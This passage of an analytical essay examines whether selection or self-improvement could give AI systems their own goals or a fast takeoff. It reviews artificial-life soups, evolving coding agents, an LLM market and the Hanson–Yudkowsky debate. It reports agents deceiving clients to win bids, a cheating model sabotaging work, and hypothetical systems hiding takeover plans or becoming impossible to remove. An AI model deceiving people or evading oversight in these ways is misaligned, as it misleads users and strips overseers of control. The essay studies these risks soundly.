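Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether copying could begin without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In their programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or repeat a stretch of code. The simulation picks two strings at random, joins them, runs them as one program, and separates them again, without scoring the results. Because the instructions and the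 data share the same string, running it can rewrite either half.

To detect copying, the researchers calculated

$$H-\frac{K}{n},$$

where $H$ is the entropy per byte, a measure of how varied the individual bytes are, and $K/n$ is the size of the compressed soup divided by its original length. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and cannot be compressed, so they score about 0. If copies of one string with 64 different bytes filled the soup, the entropy would be 6 bits per byte, but the soup would compress to almost nothing, and the score would be close to 6.

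Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They were rarely there from the start, since they took over within 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs. Even when the researchers put a working self-copying program into the soup, it took over in only 22 per cent of short runs. In the others, different programs often overwrote it first.

The researchers concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. Two years later, an overlapping team reached a different conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs a single program repeatedly beside random partners and checks whether the program still copies itself. The detector could find the first copier in a soup, even if that copier soon died out. On average, the soup had to produce about 5 million programs before a copier appeared.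 Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but drawing strings in which half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to discover copying, but it is still necessary for copying to spread, because a copier needs other strings to write over.

The chance of a copier appearing also depends on how short a copier can be. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in the language SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and in a modified version it was 25. Neither soup produced a copier in billions of executions, although a hand-written one quickly spread. A random string has about one chance in 4 billion of beginning with four particular bytes, but about one in 10⁶⁰ of beginning with 25. Many different strings can work as copiers, so the true odds are better, but they still fall steeply with length.

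Copiers kept changing after they had taken over. In a soup that used the instructions of the Z80, a real processor, several kinds of copier coexisted until a more robust kind replaced them. The new kind used an instruction that copies whole blocks of memory. In another version, the simulation could start running code at any point, and starting in the middle of a copier usually caused an error. The copiers there tended to have a long stretch of useless code before the code that did the copying, probably because it made such errors less likely.

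This padding protects the copier, but nothing in the program represents a danger or a wish to avoid it. Versions with padding failed less often. The same is true of the parasites in Tierra. So selection can produce traits that help a program survive without giving it the goal of surviving. All the improvements in these soups also related to copying, so they are not evidence that the programs were becoming more general.

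### Agents that rewrite their own code

Small programs have to evolve every ability from random changes, but an agent built on a language model can already write software, so it can propose changes that are likely to work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this ability to evolve coding agents. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would alter itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

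It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its own code to add it.
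3. The software tests the new agent on programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

If the odds in the first step were exactly proportional to an agent's score divided by its number of offspring, an agent with a score of 40 per cent and four offspring would have a third of the chance of one with a score of 30 per cent and one offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance, so a line of descent can recover from a bad change. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

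After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were practical, such as replacing a few lines without rewriting a whole file, or making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving themselves.

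The changes also worked outside the conditions in which they had evolved. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. This is a gain in breadth, but only within programming. It came from making better use of the language model, whose weights held nearly all the agent's knowledge and did not change.

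Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open evolution and stress that its agents also get better at improving themselves. Boudry sees it as breeding and quotes the chatbot Claude, which compared the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

Boudry is right about selection, because Zhang and colleagues chose both the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not edit either. But unlike corn plants, the agents design their own offspring, so people can control selection without knowing what changes will appear. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also let the agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and improved in more than one field. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes,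 instead changes how the search works, guiding it by the merits of whole family lines. Selection in all these systems remains under human control as long as people's tests determine which agents survive.

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolation and found no harmful behaviour, but they warned that selecting for test scores alone could strengthen faults that the tests do not measure.

### A market for arithmetic

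Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a side effect of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

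Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not check answers but charged one unit per token the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new one replaced it. To create the new agent, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only this prompt.

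No agent learned the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. Claude also knew nothing about the market when it rewrote the prompts. The agents could not have planned to beat the rules, as a reward-hacking model might. Any adaptation had to come from the survival of some prompts over others.

The pressure was strong in both markets. In the market where mistakes cost money, an agent with accuracy $p$ gained an average of $100-500(1-p)$ units per round, so it lost money unless it was right at least 80 per cent of the time. At the start, the agents averaged 37 per cent. In the market where tokens cost money, an agent could afford only 100 tokens per answer. The average agent started out using 309, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round.

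Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times and obtained these averages:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral control had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts could still change and pass between agents, but performance did not affect which ones spread. Any steady trend would therefore have to come from the rewriting itself.

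Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points. On its own, a change that consistent across ten runs would have a 3.9 per cent probability of arising by chance. But the researchers made 12 comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. To correct for this, they multiplied the smallest of the 12 probabilities by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. This one was the tenth smallest, so they multiplied it by three and got 11.7 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance.

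A non-significant result from ten runs does not rule out drift. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which may lead to more careful work. The safest way to measure the effect of selection is therefore to compare each market's last round with the control's. By that measure, fining errors raised accuracy by 27 points instead of 57, and charging for tokens lowered it by 57 points instead of 27. Both differences were significant. The market that charged for tokens also used significantly fewer tokens than the control, but the other market's higher token use was not significant.

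### Why a trait that nobody priced still moved

In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though agents were neither penalized for wrong answers nor rewarded for right ones. This happened because agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and made fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral control, so selection had not created it.

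The Price equation shows how selection on one trait moves another. Let $t$ be an agent's token use and $a$ its accuracy, and suppose that the number of copies it leaves depends only on tokens, so that $w=k-bt$. Selection then changes average accuracy by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,a)}{\bar w}=-\frac{b}{\bar w}\operatorname{Cov}(t,a),$$

which is negative whenever the agents that use more tokens are also more accurate. For example, suppose half the agents use 400 tokens and get 60 per cent of answers right, while the other half use 200 and get 20 per cent right. If the first kind leaves 0.8 copies each and the second 1.2, average token use falls from 300 to 280 in one generation, and accuracy falls from 40 to 36 per cent.

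The change is visible in the prompts. When errors cost money, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. When tokens cost money, they included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

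Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, because the agents used few resources while giving useless answers. The agents had no interest in doing this, so the experiment is direct evidence that a harmful trait can spread through a population without anyone selecting for it or any agent aiming at it.

Real customers would probably notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater in work that people can't easily check or don't bother to check. The study also used only one model, one kind of task and a replacement rule written by the researchers, and the agents never interacted. It shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it would in a real market.

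### Selection and self-revision

Other experiments on the "evolution" of language-model agents let the agents reason about how to do better. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combined this with selection. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient would get twice that amount. No two agents were paired more than once, but the donor could see how the recipient had recently treated another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies and wrote their own modified versions of them. The experiment ran for ten generations.

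Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents gave mixed results. Claude's results seemed to depend on how generous the first generation was. First-generation agents gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of their resources on average in the three successful runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. When agents could also spend resources to reduce another player's, the Claude groups generally did better still, while the Gemini agents punished so often that they became poorer.

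The results are evidence that selection among AI agents need not favour selfishness, but they don't show how much of the change selection caused. The agents knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. Newcomers in the best Claude run were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, which suggests that Claude's tendencies when writing strategies may have pushed the group towards cooperation. The experiment had no neutral control to measure this.

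*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used no selection, neither removing losing agents nor copying winning ones. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile that did not quite fit the client's needs. In one case, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, but one bidder would need 21 days and the other would charge $6,500. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions once.

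After this revision, agents won far more often. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent when its instructions did not mention deception, and the share of its statements containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Ying and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that competition makes deception emerge as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals using a different strategy cannot displace. Deception was already common before the revision. Without any instruction to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions beforehand and in 90 to 98 per cent afterwards. Testing whether deception is stable would also require a population in which honest and deceptive agents competed over many generations.

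The comparison with honest bidding is also unclear. Before revising their instructions, some agents in a smaller test were advised not to lie. Gemini then won every contract, but it still made more than five false claims per session by the study's count.

The three experiments give different kinds of evidence about intention. The bidders were told to win and worked out how, so their deception served an assigned goal. The players in the donation game were also told their goal, which was to finish with as many units as possible. Only the agents in the arithmetic market had no information that would let them work out what would keep them in use.

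### Where a general agent would have to come from

None of these experiments turned a narrow system into a general agent. The early programs gained little beyond better ways of copying themselves and, in Avida, the ability to do the calculations that people rewarded. The language models were general before the experiments, and selection or revision only changed how agents used the models' existing abilities. The token market made its agents worse at their only task.

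The evolved prompts come closer to a goal that nobody set. No person wrote "You are a silent calculator" or decided that such prompts should spread. But the agents were still following their instructions and had not acquired a goal they would pursue against them. A different prompt would have made them behave differently.

The lack of any visible survival drive in these experiments is weak evidence that selection could not produce one. Boudry thinks such a drive would take thousands of generations of uncontrolled selection to evolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and the other experiments with language models ran for a few dozen at most. Also, the agents in the arithmetic market could protect themselves only by answering differently.

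Researchers could test this by adding to the market a command whose only effect is to protect an agent from removal, still without telling the agents about bankruptcy. If prompts that lead agents to use the command spread faster than they do in a neutral control, selection will have produced self-protection. This might be just a habit, like the padding in front of the copiers. To find out, the researchers could disable the command, offer a different form of protection, and see whether the agents look for it.

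## The fast takeoff version of the claim

The best-known version of the claim describes a much faster process than selection, which works over many generations. In this version, an AI system finds ways to improve itself, uses its new ability to find more, and goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or months. Along the way it becomes an agent and its goals change, and its owners do not respond in time. Writers on AI risk call this rapid improvement a fast takeoff, or "foom".

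### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could outdo anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

His argument is about ability, not goals. Yudkowsky combined the two in an argument that he debated with Hanson in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky pointed out that human discoveries have improved tools, schools and institutions but left the brains that make the discoveries much as they were. An AI able to rewrite its own program would improve the system making the improvements. He thought that a single project might therefore overtake the rest of the world, with disastrous results if its system had the wrong goals. Hanson replied that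 progress mostly consists of many small innovations, which organisations copy from one another or sell. He expected AI to speed up the whole economy without any one project leaving the others behind.

Hanson expects rapid change. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) predicted that some time in the next few centuries the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He considers AI the most likely cause. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one small part of the world could outpace everything else before anyone noticed.

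### Five requirements

A month later, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson broke the scenario down into things that would all have to happen:

1. A system that tries to improve itself finds a way of doing so that is far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude of gain.
3. The system turns from a tool into an agent.
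4. Its goals change radically as it grows.
5. Its owners, who test and monitor a very profitable product, do not notice.

Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent. He argued that sudden large advances are rare, that few techniques improve many abilities at once, and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technique secret for long. He also thinks companies have good reason to test their systems in detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for any damage the systems cause.

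If each requirement has a probability of 30 per cent and they are independent, the probability of all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. As with the steps of the main claim, this multiplication misleads if the requirements share a cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some simple, general method of reasoning exists and that someone will soon find it. If so, each requirement has a probability of 90 per cent, because the same method would bring speed, breadth and the ability to plan and conceal. If not, each has a probability of 25 per cent. Taken alone, a requirement then has a probability of 31.5 per cent, almost the same as before. Multiplying five of these gives 0.31 per cent, but the correct figure is

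$$0.1\times 0.9^5+0.9\times 0.25^5\approx 0.06,$$

or 6 per cent, about 19 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the method exists, so that is what the two sides would have to argue about.

Some of the requirements may also be unnecessary. An agent that had the wrong goal from the start, like the one in CoinRun, would not need its goals to change. Owners might notice the danger and continue anyway because a rival was close behind. Removing one requirement from the independent calculation raises the result from 0.24 to 0.81 per cent.

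### Shapira's reply

Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns, answered Hanson in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He mainly objects to using past economic growth as a guide. He argues that to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity, we would work out what that much energy does, and the pace of earlier economic transitions would be irrelevant. In his view, we need to understand a mechanism before we can know which trends apply to it. Shapira compares the present to a pile of uranium close to the point where each splitting atom sets off more than one other.

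Shapira's answers to the separate requirements all rely on the system's intelligence. A superintelligent system would not have to keep its method from rivals, because it could build its own highly productive economy. If it was not openly an agent, it would contain a part that worked like one, so a small modification would make it an agent. In effect, he proposes intelligence as a shared cause, like the one in the example.

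Hanson replied in the comments that the system becomes superintelligent only after the takeoff, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another reader thought ordinary failings could explain it, since companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run, and many of their staff did not believe in sudden jumps. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. The reader replied that most software has unfixed bugs, and that a system planning a takeover would be unlikely to start by annoying customers.

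Hanson is right about the order of events, and for the early stages his point removes most of the support for Shapira's answers. But the reader's point does not depend on superintelligence, and later events support it. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days while OpenAI was testing the agents responsible. Those agents were not improving themselves, however, and people did find out what they had done.

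Hanson also complained that Shapira offered no other way to estimate how fast AI would improve. Shapira answered that designs able to plan for almost any outcome must exist and are probably simple, so he saw no reason the path to the first one should be long. His answer doesn't give a rate either, since a simple design can still be hard to find, just as some mathematical proofs that fit on a page took centuries to discover.

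### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave a reason to expect an AI system's goals to go wrong just when its abilities leap. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to work well in areas far from its training, but whatever kept its behaviour in line with people's wishes fails to carry over. Abilities carry over more easily because the world corrects false beliefs. An engineer with a wrong theory of bridges will see bridges fall down wherever they stand. Nothing in the world similarly corrects a system that wants the wrong thing.

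Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to make simple tools and deal with rivals. The resulting intelligence also worked for mathematics and space travel, but the pursuit of reproduction did not carry over in the same way.

Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause with no counterpart in AI training. Evolution shapes genes, which set up a brain and its basic drives. The brain then learns a huge amount in one lifetime, but for most of the human past, nearly all of that knowledge was lost when the person died. Once people could pass on much more of what they knew through language and culture, knowledge built up over the centuries, although brains hardly changed.

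A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each generation learns 100 units in a lifetime and passes on a fraction $c$ of everything it knows. In the long run, each generation will know

$$\frac{100}{1-c}$$

units. With $c=0.1$ that is 111 units, and with $c=0.99$ it is 10,000, a ninetyfold rise without any change in how well individuals learn. In AI, engineers have always been able to keep the weights, data and code from one system to the next. Most of the benefit of better transmission is therefore already part of ordinary progress.

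Pope's reply removes the precedent for sudden leaps but does not rule them out, and he accepted that AI systems doing AI research might cause a fast takeoff. AI agents still lose much of what they work out during a long job, unless developers later train on the record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), mentions that discovering algorithms that learn efficiently and update a model's weights during use could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

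On a small scale, the CoinRun agent showed the pattern that Soares describes, but a change in the game caused it, without any leap in the agent's ability. Experiments like that cannot show whether a general system would still behave well after such a leap.

### Diminishing returns and slow diffusion

Good's conclusion holds only if designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Thorstad doubts this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as with the ratings of chess programs. Some parts of the process may also not speed up, and by Amdahl's law these would limit how much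 faster the whole process could get.

François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning, made a related argument in 2017. He thinks no mind improves itself alone, because people depend on the tools and knowledge of a whole civilisation. Science already produces better instruments and computers that help it make further progress, yet in his view it advances at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

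These arguments show that feedback need not lead to an explosion, but AI might supply the extra effort that research requires. An eighteenfold increase in effort over about four decades is only 7 per cent a year. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on the automation of AI research, predicts that within a year or two the leading laboratories' effective workforces will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Those workers would still have to share computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Adding computers requires more buildings and power, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

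Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are any use. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, ability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used in training. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves it at 100 until $T$ rises too.

Paul Christiano accepted in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that AI would greatly speed up its own development, but he expected people to see this coming. He argued that before anyone builds a system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and people will use it. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year, roughly four times the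 present rate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world slowly even if its abilities grow quickly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners first had to reorganise the buildings and the work. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change suddenly, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden change inside an AI company, where the product is software and staff can use a new model before its release. Cunningham and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic in which its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though progress may not have grown in proportion.

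### When feedback runs away

Suppose that improving an AI system by one unit allows it to find another 0.7 units of improvement, which lead to another 0.49, and so on. The total is

$$1+0.7+0.7^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.7}\approx 3.3.$$

If each unit of improvement in an AI system leads to another 0.7 units in the next round, self-improvement more than triples the original gain and then fades out. At 0.9, one unit grows to a total of 10. At 1, every round adds another unit, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before. AI systems help to improve themselves both below and above this threshold, so evidence that AI is helping to build AI does not show that a takeoff is coming.

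Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a feedback number much as epidemiologists calculate how many people each patient infects:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much one unit of ability raises the productivity of research, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing and other delays, and $\sigma$ is how much harder each unit makes further progress. If $a$ is 12 per cent, $\sigma$ is 8 per cent and half the benefit reaches the next system, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.75. If a company improves its procedures so that 80 per cent does, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.2, although its models are no more intelligent. There is therefore no particular level of intelligence at which a takeoff begins. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, for example because a company keeps buying more computers.

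Even with $\mathcal{R}$ above 1, a takeoff could be slow. An improvement speeds up research only after it is built into a working successor. If that takes $\tau$ years, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than $\ln\mathcal{R}/\tau$ a year, however much research the company does. With $\mathcal{R}=1.2$ and six months between systems, the effect takes at least 23 months to double. With one month between systems, it takes about four months. A takeoff within weeks would therefore require a new system every few days or much stronger feedback.

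The acceleration may also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's examples, research becomes harder as it approaches a limit, so that $\sigma=2/(1-x)$ when research has covered a fraction $x$ of the distance. If $\chi a$ stays at 4, then $\mathcal{R}=2(1-x)$, which is above 1 only for the first half of the distance. A major scientific discovery could move the limit further away and start another period of acceleration.

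Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold even when no company in it has. Suppose each unit of progress at one of two companies leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival, which reads its papers and hires its staff. If both improve by one unit, each will gain 1.1 units in the next round. A takeoff might therefore happen without one project keeping its method secret, which Hanson's version requires. But many companies would then improve together, as Hanson expected, and no single system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

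### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the feedback at today's AI companies. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, and multiply three quantities. The first is how fast algorithms improve compared with the growth in research effort. Both seemed to be tripling every year, so they set this ratio at 1. The second, $u$, is the proportional increase in effective research effort from one more point on the index. The third is how many points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is roughly 6.5. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

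$$1\times u\times 6.5>1,$$

so $u$ has to be above about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer version had made its research 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold benefit. Spread over 16 points, this is a factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or a 9 per cent increase, which gives a feedback of about 0.6. In the simple model, one unit of gain would grow to about 2.5 and stop. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, in which case the feedback was weaker still.

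This estimate is easy to overturn, however. It averages over a period in which agents improved greatly, and if the whole benefit had come with the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve threefold each year, but they list a newer estimate of tenfold. If research effort still only tripled, the first quantity would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual benefit. But research effort has probably grown faster too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

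AI companies report that AI does far more of the work than it did a year ago. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. These findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

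At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes. He guesses that the steep rise after late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use agents, not how much they gain from using them. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, also from September, the writer Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's models had made little progress on tests drawn from the company's real research.

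An open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a more independent measure. People made the training 33 times as fast over 82 improvements. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth some $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 per cent, and so far AI agents have made only small contributions. The models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the easy gains were gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and the agent's successes to low-hanging fruit. On this picture, a new model brings a burst of improvements that soon slows down, but a later model with a longer reach could bring another.

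### Better at AI research, or better at everything

Even if AI research accelerates itself, the resulting systems might not improve equally at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help improve algorithms from those that matter for the rest of the economy. Only the first kind has to feed back into research, so companies might see runaway improvement in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

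In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) goes further and disputes that automated AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. He argues that a system can't become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that for many kinds of problem the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. A million copies of a model could test a new training method overnight, but they could not learn within a week how patients fare five years after an operation. Better methods might still allow a system to learn much more from the same experience, so the argument is a reason to expect delay in such fields, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be.

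Forecasts remain far apart, but they do not contradict one another because they concern different events. In a survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would become three times as fast by 2029, while the median among forecasters with outstanding records was 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might still need a year to build that successor. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

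### Which objections have held up

Agents are now ordinary products, so Hanson's requirement that a tool turn into an agent no longer makes the scenario much less likely. Any argument that relied on agents staying rare has also failed. But agents spread because companies built them to sell, so their spread is not evidence of a hidden cause that would also bring about the other requirements. In the earlier example, the whole scenario had a probability of 6 per cent. Seeing agents would raise that to 19 per cent if only the hidden method could make them likely, but to only about 7 per cent if companies would have built them anyway.

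Hanson's claim that techniques rarely improve many abilities at once is also weaker than it was, because the same basic training made language models better at translation, programming and mathematics. But those gains took years of rising costs and a long series of separate innovations, which fits his account of how progress happens.

His other doubts have held up better. Nobody has reported a method of self-improvement that is far faster than every earlier one and works across many orders of magnitude, and no company has left all its rivals far behind. There is also no clear case of a model whose goals changed radically because it became more capable. The models trained on insecure code turned malicious abruptly, but the data people trained them on caused that change.

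### Own goals with and without a takeoff

None of the feedback formulas contains a term for goals. Burtsev counts the people, computers and testing procedures as parts of the system that improves, so $\mathcal{R}$ could be above 1 while people still chose every research aim. Drexler's collection of services could take off this way without including any agent with its own goals.

A system could also acquire its own goal without any takeoff. Anthropic's cheating model began to sabotage work during ordinary training, without a sudden jump in ability. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but he also described how influence-seeking systems might slowly become impossible to remove.

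Speed matters because it determines how long people have to find and correct a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden acceleration would leave less time for safeguards. Suppose a model has an unwanted goal that passes to its successors, and people need six months to discover and remove it. If a new model appears once a year, they can finish before the next one. If a new model appears every two weeks, 13 further generations will have inherited the goal by then, and the models might also have written many of the tests people were using to look for the fault. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, which would make monitoring those systems and shaping their behaviour much more important.
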